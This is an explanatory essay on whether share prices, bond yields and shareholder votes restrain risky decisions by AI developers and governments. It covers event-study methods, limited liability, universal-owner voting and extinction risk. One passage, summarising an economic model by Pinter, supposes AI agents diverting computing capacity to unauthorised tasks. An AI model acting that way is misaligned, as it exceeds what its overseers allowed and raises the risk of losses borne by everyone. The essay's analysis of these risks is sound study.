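# Do financial markets restrain risky decisions by AI developers and governments?

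## What market discipline is and how price reactions are measured

Market discipline is the process by which investors notice the risks a company or government is taking, price them into its shares and bonds, and so push it to behave differently. Economists developed the idea mainly for banks. In 1999 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed making it one of three pillars of the rules, alongside capital requirements and official supervision.

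The same idea now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need enormous sums from investors, and governments that set AI policy need to borrow. Some people expect investors to hold both back from reckless decisions. Others think investors reward whoever moves fastest. Still others think share prices cannot reflect the largest harms, because no company could pay for them. These arguments often fail to separate whether a price moved from whether anyone changed a decision because of it. A company's shares can fall 5% on news of an unsafe product without the company changing what it does.

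### Monitoring and influence

*Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Bliss and Flannery, 2000) divides market discipline into monitoring and influence. Monitoring means that investors understand changes in a firm's condition and promptly build them into the prices of its securities. Influence means that a change in price leads managers to address the problem. By 2000 economists had plenty of evidence of monitoring at banks but very little of influence, and most of the evidence of influence came from rare events such as the removal of top managers. Investors can force a firm to act in an emergency. The American railway company Penn Central, for example, had to file for bankruptcy when lenders refused to renew its short-term debt. Regulators were hoping for gentler and more routine influence.

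Bliss and Flannery looked for market discipline at 107 American bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks) between 1986 and 1997. They tested whether managers acted differently after the company's shares or bonds had done badly, tracking 18 possible responses such as issuing shares, changing the dividend or cutting staff. They also tested whether investors welcomed those responses, since a response that doesn't benefit investors is hardly discipline. Past returns helped to predict 12 of the 18 responses, but share prices reacted clearly to only three or four of them, depending on the specification, and bond prices to one. They concluded that market influence was "more a matter of faith than of empirical evidence."

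As they point out, their method cannot detect gambles that managers never take because they expect investors to punish them, so the study probably gives a lower bound on how much investors restrain risk-taking. Similarly, a study of AI releases will miss any release that a company quietly dropped for fear of hurting its share price.

Risk also affects investors differently. Shareholders keep most of the gain if a gamble succeeds and can lose no more than they put in, a rule called limited liability. Bondholders get a fixed payment at best, so extra risk mostly hurts them. In Bliss and Flannery's sample, a bank's shares and bonds moved in opposite directions in 35% of quarters.

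Later work on banks suggests that market influence may exist but encourage risk. Baele, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2014), in *Do stock markets discipline US bank holding companies*, found that managers adjust important strategic choices after a warning from the stock market, such as a share price much more volatile than those of the best similar banks. Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016), using data from 2007 and 2013, found that market discipline rewards risk-taking at some of the largest American institutions.

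Market influence should be relatively easy to detect at banks, because they carry so much debt that small losses hit shareholders hard, and they file detailed accounts every quarter. AI developers publish nothing comparable about the dangers of their models. If influence is hard to establish even at banks, nobody should assume it exists at AI companies.

### Four links in the chain

For a price to restrain a dangerous decision, four things all have to happen.

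1. **The risk becomes known.** Investors cannot charge for a danger that only a few engineers have seen.
2. **Investors stand to bear some of the harm.** They may lose through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a ban.
3. **The price moves.** Enough investors act on what they know to shift the share price or the cost of borrowing.
4. **The decision-maker changes course.** Somebody with authority delays, redesigns or cancels because of the price, or because of the price they expect.

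Suppose a new model makes it much easier to break into hospital computers. Investors may never hear of the weakness before release. If they do, they may expect the hospitals, not the developer, to pay for the damage. If they expect lawsuits and sell their shares, the chief executive may still judge that losing six months to a rival would cost more.

Bliss and Flannery list similar conditions for market discipline but leave out the second. For a bank it hardly needs stating, because losses from bad loans fall first on the bank's own investors. Harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality, does not automatically affect the price.

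### What gives a price its power

A fall in a company's share price affects the company through particular channels, not by directly reducing its cash. Some companies have closed several of these channels.

A fall in a company's share price affects it most directly when it issues new shares. A company worth $100 billion that needs $10 billion must give new investors about 9% of itself. If its value has halved, it must give them about 17%. This makes raising money more expensive but doesn't necessarily prevent it. *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the Chinese developer MiniMax raising the US$2 billion from new shares and convertible bonds while its stock was falling.

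Borrowing costs work in a similar way and are usually measured by the bond spread, the extra yield a borrower pays over a safer bond of the same maturity. Traders also watch credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, so their prices rise with the perceived risk of default. A company that funds itself from profits can ignore both measures for a long time.

Paying executives in shares ties their wealth to the share price. Executives also fear takeovers, because a low share price makes the company cheap to buy and a buyer can replace them. However, the founders of Meta and Alphabet hold shares with enough extra votes to block any bid. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has restricted its investors further. According to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026), its commercial investors accepted no voting rights and a five-year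 ban on selling, while a state-backed fund got votes and no such ban.

Employee stock may be the most important channel of market discipline at an AI lab, because researchers are scarce and rivals recruit them hard. A falling share price reduces researchers' pay and makes competitors' offers more attractive. DeepSeek reportedly raised outside money partly to offer its researchers stock options at a competitive valuation. Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day the company went public, as Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

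A government has no shares and cannot be taken over, but market prices still affect it. If it refinances $1 trillion of debt in a year, each percentage point rise in yields adds about $10 billion to its annual interest bill. Public pension funds own shares, so a stock market crash leaves a shortfall that taxpayers or pensioners must cover. A crash also reduces tax receipts from capital gains and stock awards, and voters who lose savings may vote against the government at the next election. These effects reflect individual decisions much less clearly than a share price does. Inflation, growth and total debt drive a government's bond yield, so the effect of one decision about AI will rarely be distinguishable.

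### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to find out whether news moved a share's price. They compare the share's return with the return they would have expected without the news, and call the difference the abnormal return. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the standard procedure.

The researcher begins by fixing the event and the event window, the days over which to look for an effect. The window usually includes the day after the announcement, in case the news came out after trading closed. Next comes the choice of companies, with a rule that does not favour a particular answer. The researcher then takes an earlier stretch of ordinary trading, often 120 or 250 days, and fits a straight line through the share's daily returns plotted against those of a broad index. The slope of the line is beta, which measures how strongly the share tends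 to move with the market. The intercept is alpha, the share's average daily drift when the market is flat. The event days stay out of this calculation so that the news cannot contaminate the yardstick. Then:

**abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)**

In a made-up case, an AI company worth $1 trillion announces that its new model has a serious flaw. Its shares fall 4% that day while the market falls 1%. Its beta is 1.5 and its alpha is 0, so on an ordinary day with the market down 1%, the shares would have fallen 1.5%. The abnormal return is −4% − (0 + 1.5 × −1%) = −2.5%, or a loss of $25 billion.

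An abnormal return of 2.5% does not by itself show that investors reacted to an event, because share prices also move for no visible reason. If a share's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2%, a typical figure in MacKinlay's calculations, an abnormal return of at least 2.5% in either direction occurs by chance on roughly one trading day in five. The return would have to exceed about 3.9% in either direction to be distinguishable from noise at the usual 5% significance level.

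The remedy is to average over many events. MacKinlay took 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Index and sorted them by whether profits beat, matched or missed analysts' forecasts. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.97% for good news and −0.68% for bad news, with standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points. It was close to zero for results in line with forecasts. With hundreds of events, the method clearly detected average effects smaller than 1%.

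### Where event studies go wrong

**Small samples.** Studies of AI rarely have 600 events. MacKinlay calculated how often the standard test would detect a real effect. The figures below assume a true abnormal return of 2%.

| Number of events | Chance of detection, calm share (standard deviation 2%) | Chance of detection, volatile share (standard deviation 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 61% | 20% |
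| 10 | 89% | 35% |
| 20 | 99% | 61% |

A study of one event would usually miss a 2% price move, even though that is $20 billion for a $1 trillion company. A finding of "no significant reaction" to a single AI incident is therefore very weak evidence that investors did not care. These figures also assume that events are independent. If ten AI shares fall on the same afternoon over the same news, that is closer to one observation than to ten.

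Companies often release a model in the week they report earnings, or alongside a large contract, and the formula cannot separate their effects on the share price. Some of the noise is mechanical. Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, reported that expiring lock-ups, the periods in which early holders may not sell, would free shares worth $11.5 billion. A fall in the share price that week could easily be mistaken for a judgement on the companies' conduct. Shorter windows include less unrelated news, but they miss anything that investors take weeks to work out. In one of MacKinlay's comparisons, the chance of detecting a 1% effect across 50 companies dropped from 94% with daily data to 12% with monthly data.

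**Anticipated events.** A price responds only to the part of the news that surprises investors. Suppose a regulatory ban would cost a company 10% of its value and investors already think it 80% likely. The shares will already have lost about 8%, so they drop only about 2 points more on the day of the ban. In MacKinlay's earnings data, about half of the total movement up to and including the announcement day came in the 20 trading days before it. AI companies promote their releases for weeks beforehand, and leaks are common, so a flat price on launch day can mean that the price already reflected what investors expected.

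**Spillover into the comparison index.** The formula is accurate only if the news did not move the market itself. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example from 2020, when the chipmaker Intel disclosed long delays and its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise lifts any index that contains it, so the formula predicts too high a return for Intel and overstates its loss. When bad news pulls rivals down too, the formula understates the loss. In the made-up case above, suppose that 0.4 points of the market's 1% fall came from investors selling other AI shares because of the same flaw. The comparison should then use a market fall of 0.6%, which makes the abnormal return −3.1%, or a loss of $31 billion instead of $25 billion.

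This is a serious problem for AI, where one company's announcement can move share prices across whole industries. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Johannesson and colleagues suggest dropping the affected rivals from the index, building a different index, or using minute-by-minute prices. A result is much more credible if several of these methods produce it.

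### Which AI developers have a share price

All of this requires publicly traded shares, and until recently several leading developers had none. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been public for years, but their AI work sits beside businesses such as advertising, shopping and cloud computing, so it is hard to tell how much of a price move is about AI. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026), so investors in that AI lab also own a rocket business. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong the same year. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026).

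Anthropic's listing gives researchers the purest price yet for a leading American developer, but almost no history to compare it with. The shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A couple of weeks of trading is too little to estimate a reliable beta. For new shares, MacKinlay describes a cruder method that sets alpha to 0 and beta to 1, and so subtracts the market's return from the share's. If the true beta is 1.5, this method gives −3% instead of −2.5% in the made-up case, a $5 billion error.

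OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, remains private. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that its chief executive had ruled out a 2026 listing, saying safety work came first. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was still private in September and planned to list in Hong Kong and Shanghai, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*. DeepSeek was aiming to list in Shanghai in 2027 at the earliest.

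People can still invest in the private companies indirectly, by buying shares in listed companies that own part of them. Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank hold large stakes in OpenAI, and Alibaba has invested in Moonshot. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia are less directly linked, through sales that depend on what the developers spend. All these share prices are poor measures of how investors react to news about a private developer. If a stake in the developer makes up 5% of a listed company's value, and bad news cuts the developer's value by 10%, the listed share should fall by 0.5%, which is well within its normal daily movement.

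## Why shareholders might favour caution, and why they might favour speed

Shareholders who care only about money could still want an AI developer to hold back a dangerous model if an accident would cost them more than waiting would. People who expect markets to restrain developers think this is often the case, while those who expect markets to hurry developers think waiting usually costs more.

### The case that investors want caution

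A common example of what an accident can cost shareholders is BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which released about 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements and lost $105 billion of market value, a fall of 55%, according to Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*. They credit investors with pushing BP to disclose its liabilities and improve its safety rules, but that pressure came after the spill. To prevent the spill, investors would have had to value BP less for its poor safety before the accident.

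Tomei and colleagues want insurers, auditors, large customers and investors to act before an accident. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, for instance, owners fitted new roofs to get better rates. The video-call company Zoom hired outside security firms after its weak encryption drew scrutiny, and then introduced end-to-end encryption. Investors can ask about dangers before they put money in, so they have the most power over companies that need to raise more. Some AI suppliers already promise to cover their customers' losses without limit in order to keep selling, which shifts part of those losses to the suppliers' own investors. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

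A business that puts an AI model in front of its customers takes the blame when the model goes wrong, so it has a reason to pay for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one developer sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and help it take sales from its rivals, so competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The developer may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, but not catastrophes.

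According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a company that releases risky models could lose its users' trust, so its long-run incentive for safety might be stronger than short-term competition suggests. This was a conjecture, because direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking at the time.

Anthropic's founders built their company on a similar belief, that safety and commercial success "go hand in hand", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety.

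A few investors have asked for caution. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarises a 2023 essay in which Ian Hogarth, who invests in AI startups, called on companies to slow down and cooperate. His reason was that very powerful AI could destroy the human race. He didn't argue that a slower company would earn its shareholders more.

The most ambitious version of the restraint view concerns investors who own shares in nearly every large company. Index funds, which buy every share in a market index, have made BlackRock and Vanguard large shareholders in most big American companies. If one developer's model helped criminals to shut down banks, airlines and shops, these "universal owners" would lose money on those investments. They should therefore want the developer to be careful even if that reduces its profit. Coffee (2021) expressed this hope in *The Future of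 Disclosure*: "Owning the market, the 'universal' shareholder will protect the market."

### The case that investors want speed

In September 2026, after Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slowdown (a deliberate delay in developing more capable models), the Wall Street analyst Dan Ives expected that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. He also noted that China wasn't slowing down. Another analyst, Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thought that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow. The labs had not announced a halt to training, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down", Luria told Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*.

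Anthropic gave investors a similar message in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, a few weeks before its shares began trading. As the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but wants the whole industry to adopt the other parts of a slowdown. Its core plan is to have its models help build better models, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

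Anthropic's recent sales give some support to the idea that customers leave a developer whose models fall behind. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz considered a slowdown. He blamed it mainly on models that compared less well with OpenAI's, but also mentioned complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data and a possible summer lull. One quarter of sales isn't enough to separate these causes, and growth of 45% is not evidence that customers left in large numbers, though the slowdown suggests that they notice small differences between models.

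Dependence on outside money can push a company to hurry, although the restraint view treats it as a source of caution. Many AI startups run at large losses and have promised rapid growth. If they stall, investors may stop funding them or force a sale to owners who will expand them faster, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025). Investors who examine a company's safety closely before investing may later press it just as hard on sales. Listed companies also have to show progress every quarter, which leaves little time for safety work that takes months or years, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

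Anthropic is a less clear case of this pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so no investor could soon leave it short of money. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash, and the rest must come from sales or new investors.

Some analysts think a commitment to caution could lower what investors will pay for a company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' money against a public purpose, and this could lead some investors to discount the stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Caution has already lost the company one customer. It refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to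 stop using the models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

### When delay pays shareholders

Both views fit into one inequality. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model now or spend several months making it safer. Shareholders gain from the delay when

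**(p − q) × s × H > G**

- p is the chance of an accident if the company releases now.
- q is the chance of an accident if it waits.
- H is the total harm the accident would do.
- s is the share of that harm the company would pay for, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.
- G is the profit the company loses by waiting.

Suppose releasing an AI system now carries a 2% chance of an accident that would cause $1 trillion of harm. Delaying the release would cut that chance to 1% but lose the company $5 billion in profit. The delay would spare society 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, in expected harm. If the company would pay for only 20% of the harm, the delay would save its shareholders $2 billion, which is less than the $5 billion they would lose, so they would prefer to release now.

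The answer flips at s = 50%. There the shareholders' saving is exactly $5 billion, and above that they prefer to wait. Changing G can flip it too:

| Share of harm the company pays (s) | Profit lost by waiting (G) | Expected saving from delay | Shareholders prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 billion | $2 billion | Release |
| 50% | $5 billion | $5 billion | Neither (break-even) |
| 60% | $5 billion | $6 billion | Delay |
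| 20% | $1 billion | $2 billion | Delay |
| 100% | $12 billion | $10 billion | Release |

The last row matters for policy because many proposals aim to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. If waiting costs enough, a company prefers to release even when it would pay for all of that harm.

In the inequality, investors care only about average outcomes. Tomei and colleagues also subtract a penalty for uncertainty from an investment's value, which would make investors more cautious, but they add that the penalty shrinks when investors are excited about AI.

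**The dispute about s.** People who expect markets to restrain risk-taking tend to have accidents like BP's in mind, where everyone knew whose well it was and the victims could sue. Harm from AI may be harder to pin on anyone. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its example is AI-made sexual images of real people, whose victims bear much of the harm themselves. It is clear who is responsible when a travel agency's chatbot gives a wrong answer, but much less clear how much a developer owes when thieves use its model to break into a hospital. Limited liability also caps what shareholders can lose, so s is bound to be small for the largest accidents.

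At the 11% adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic made about $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Six weeks of that profit is less than $1 billion, and the company can keep selling its existing models during a delay. A G of $5 billion therefore makes sense only if the delay would lose the company customers, staff or a technical lead that it couldn't easily win back. People who expect investors to want speed believe a delay would cause such losses.

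Albergotti (2026), however, writes in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a race to build the biggest and most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch". If customers mostly want cheap and reliable models, waiting costs much less. Luria made a similar point about hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. If AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop building data centres and profit from those they have, as Amazon did when it stopped adding warehouses after the pandemic. He thought chip suppliers such as Nvidia would suffer far more. G therefore depends on whose shares an investor holds, and it might be negative for a hyperscaler in an industry-wide slowdown.

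### How competition raises the cost of waiting

G is much larger for a company that waits alone. Suppose two developers each face the case above and would each pay for 20% of the harm from their own model. If both wait, customers have nowhere better to go, so each company loses perhaps $1 billion in postponed sales and saves $2 billion in expected costs. If only one waits, its customers move to the other, and it loses $5 billion to save $2 billion. Each therefore has a reason to release its model regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off waiting together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies when it reported fears that a lone American slowdown would hand the lead to China.

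In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered a market in which the leader takes most of the reward. Each company can improve its expected place in the race by spending less on responsible development, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The cuts may continue until even winning is barely worth it. Shareholders across the industry then bear more risk, while the companies' ranking stays roughly the same.

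Anthropic has since delayed on its own. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay counts against the idea that no company will ever wait alone. But his reasoning matches the speed view, that a delay of a given length sets a company back more when its rivals are closer.

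Competition can also shrink the left side of the inequality, because if a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, one company's delay barely changes the chance that somebody causes a disaster. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, builds a related problem into a model of the whole economy. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that hits every firm.

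Investors in this model know a common loss is possible and value their shares accordingly. But each treats its probability as given, since no single investment changes it much, so together they may build more AI capacity than is good for them. If they do, a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. The result depends on the set-up, and in a version with two industries, Pinter finds an example in which investors build too little capacity in one of them. The paper's main lesson for market discipline is that a share price can reflect a danger without giving any one investor a reason to reduce it.

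### Whether universal owners vote for caution

Universal owners, the funds that hold shares across the whole market, should be the exception because they own the developer's rivals and the companies it might harm, as well as the developer. In the made-up case, suppose other listed companies bear $300 billion of the harm, on top of the $200 billion the developer pays. The companies in such a fund's portfolio then bear 50% of the harm, compared with 20% for the developer alone. If $4 billion of the developer's $5 billion loss from waiting goes to a rival the fund also owns, the fund loses only $1 billion. Delay saves its portfolio $5 billion and costs it $1 billion, so the fund should vote for delay.

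In *Do universal owners vote to curb negative corporate externalities*, Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau (2019) tested whether such funds vote this way. They collected the votes of 213 American fund families on 13,108 shareholder resolutions at 2,352 companies between 2013 and 2016. They counted a family as a universal owner if it held more than 2,000 stocks and replaced less than 35% of its portfolio over three years. They compared how often these families supported resolutions on environmental and social harm with how often other families of similar size, age and type did.

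Universal owners supported these proposals less often than other fund families did. The same was true when Brière and colleagues looked only at climate change, human rights or discrimination, and when they dropped each universal owner from the sample in turn. The share of a family's stock funds marketed as socially responsible did predict support. This suggests that fund managers' votes depend more on their clients' values than on the financial incentives of owning shares across the whole market.

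Fund families hold different companies and so vote on different resolutions, and the study had not yet fully controlled for this. It also counts only votes, while large funds often talk to managers in private. A fund could oppose a badly written resolution and still ask for the same thing in a meeting.

*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that private pressure would be much stronger. The paper is about climate change, and some of its arguments apply to AI better than others.

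How much shareholders would pay for caution depends partly on how soon they expect the loss. An investor who discounts the future at 7% a year would pay $1.6 million today to avoid a 1% share of a $1 trillion loss in 2150, while one who used a rate of 2% would pay $777 million. The discount rate matters much less for AI, where the feared accidents may be only years away. If the same loss were five years away, the first investor would pay about $7.1 billion to avoid it and the second about $9.1 billion.

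Tallarita's argument about incentives applies more directly. Index funds compete on low fees, so they have little money to spend on trying to influence companies. If one fund pays for a campaign that prevents a disaster, its competitors' clients benefit just as much.

He also found that index funds don't mirror the whole economy. The 167 index funds run by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street that held ExxonMobil owned too much of the energy industry and too little of the places most exposed to climate change. The problem may be worse for AI. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market depended on enthusiasm for AI. An index fund that pressed for a slowdown would be acting against the interests of a large part of its own portfolio, including the chipmakers that Luria expected to suffer most. It would also gain nothing from customers who moved to OpenAI or another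 developer whose shares it doesn't hold, and its financial calculation would leave out harm to people who own no shares.

Recent votes on AI point the same way. Proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of votes in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. In 2026, a request for Alphabet's audit committee to take charge of AI oversight got 3.7%, while the most popular proposal, which asked how AI and data centres would affect Amazon's climate targets, got 18.4%. These proposals sought reports and board oversight on particular topics, so voting for one is a much smaller step than voting to hold back a model.

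The averages understate support among ordinary investors, because the founders control 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet through special shares. A proposal about the risks of improperly obtained training data got 10.2% at Meta and 12.3% at Alphabet. If the founders voted against it, at least a quarter of the other votes at each company were in favour, which is considerable support but still a minority.

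The large funds BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have also pulled back from environmental and social measures, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026). Shareholder proposals of all kinds fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, and no environmental proposal won a majority in either year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

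At several leading developers, funds would lose a shareholder vote even if they all voted together. Half of the 20 largest companies in the S&P 500 had a founder or other dominant shareholder when Tallarita wrote. Anthropic gave its founders one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the company's directors. These arrangements could protect reckless decisions as well as cautious ones from shareholders who object.

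## Harms too large to appear in a share price, and proposals to bring them in

The third view is that share prices cannot reflect the worst accidents, whether investors are cautious or in a hurry. A price can reflect the risk of leaked customer data or a run of lawsuits, because shareholders would pay for much of the damage. They would pay for only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay for the damage, and investors who had predicted it could not profit.

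### How limited liability caps the loss

The delay inequality in the previous section assumed that a company could pay its share of the harm, however large. In fact shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If V is that value, they gain from delay only when

**(p − q) × min(s × H, V) > G**

Here min means the smaller of the two amounts, and the other letters mean what they did before.

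Suppose a company worth $300 billion has a model that could cause $100 trillion of harm, close to a year's output of the world economy. Waiting to release it would cut the chance of that harm from 2% to 1% and cost $5 billion in profit. Society would save 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, in expected harm. Shareholders would save at most 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion. They would prefer to release now, although the delay would save society 200 times what it costs.

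Shareholders lose everything once the harm passes $300 billion, so a $400 billion disaster costs them the same as a $100 trillion one. They therefore gain nothing from safety work that would shrink a catastrophe from $100 trillion to $1 trillion, even if it is the most useful work the company could do.

A more valuable company has more to lose, so high AI valuations could make developers more careful. In this example, shareholders would prefer to wait if the company were worth more than $500 billion. But investors usually value a company highly because they expect large profits from it, so a delay probably costs more too.

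Lenders may also lose money if a company goes bankrupt, but no more than they lent. Index funds would lose money on their other holdings too, though their voting record suggests they rarely act on that risk. Victims and taxpayers would bear the remaining losses.

### Why extinction is different

If investors came to believe that a developer's next model had a 1% chance of ending human life, every share and bond should lose roughly 1% of its value, other things being equal, because none would pay anybody after extinction. A developer worth $300 billion would lose $3 billion, and shares in supermarkets and railways would fall by the same proportion. An event study, which subtracts the market's fall from the developer's, would show an abnormal return of about zero.

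*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) similarly argues that the risk of extinction cannot explain the gap between the returns on shares and safe government bonds, because extinction would wipe out both. Wars and depressions hurt shares much more than these bonds, so economists can look for investors' fear of them in that gap.

Extinction also removes the usual reward for spotting a danger early. An investor who knows about a hidden fault in a car can bet against the carmaker, which helps push the share price down. Someone who correctly bets that an AI system will kill everyone cannot collect after it happens, so the bet pays off only if other investors become frightened and prices move beforehand.

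Chow and colleagues found share prices hard to interpret even leaving aside the risk of extinction. Good AI could raise an AI company's profits and dangerous AI could destroy them, so its share price reflects both possibilities. A government might also seize the profits of a company that became too powerful. Faster economic growth would raise interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today and could lower share prices overall.

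High prices for AI shares might even reflect fear of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that expect AI to take much of their income. They cannot buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance. In the main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. If such a leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares relative to their dividends.

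In this model, a greater risk of extinction narrows the gap because the insurance is useless if nobody survives. The gap would also narrow if investors thought a leap in AI had become less likely, so nobody could infer fear of extinction from a fall in the price alone. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen warns that a separate result, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated.

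### What interest rates might reveal

Interest rates might still show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or dead by then. When people save less, borrowers must offer higher interest to attract loans. Chow and colleagues therefore argue that expecting either outcome from AI should raise real interest rates, which are rates adjusted for inflation.

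Their starting point is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

**r = ρ + g/σ**

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which rises with the risk of dying.
- g is the growth rate of consumption.
- σ is how willing people are to move spending from one year to another.

If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define AI that transforms the economy, gives 31%. The risk of extinction raises ρ. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the year, and expects the same income if it does, would borrow at 0%, because the expected repayment on a $10 loan is only $5. The interest rate would have to reach 100% to deter them.

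The paper grew out of an essay that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted in January 2023. They used a forecast that transformative AI had a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. They assumed a 15% chance that it would wipe out humanity and an 85% chance that growth would jump to 30%. Their model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

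They concluded that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely for decades, or investors were wrong and anyone who bet on rising rates could make a lot of money. Forecasts that transformative AI would arrive sooner fitted even less well. A 50% chance of it by 2032 should have added 6.5 percentage points to the real interest rate, which had never passed 5% in their data.

In the 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues tested the theory by comparing interest rates with professional forecasts of growth from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates.

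The evidence on extinction is weaker still, because it comes from individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Neither finding shows that fear of extinction has moved a country's interest rates.

Chow and colleagues varied the chance that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, and the interest rate their theory predicted rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. So even if the theory is right, interest rates give almost no indication of whether investors expect enormous wealth or extinction. A government that saw rates rise would not know whether to welcome AI development or stop it.

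In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for changes in US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If releases make powerful AI seem closer, the Ramsey rule suggests that long-term yields should rise. They fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

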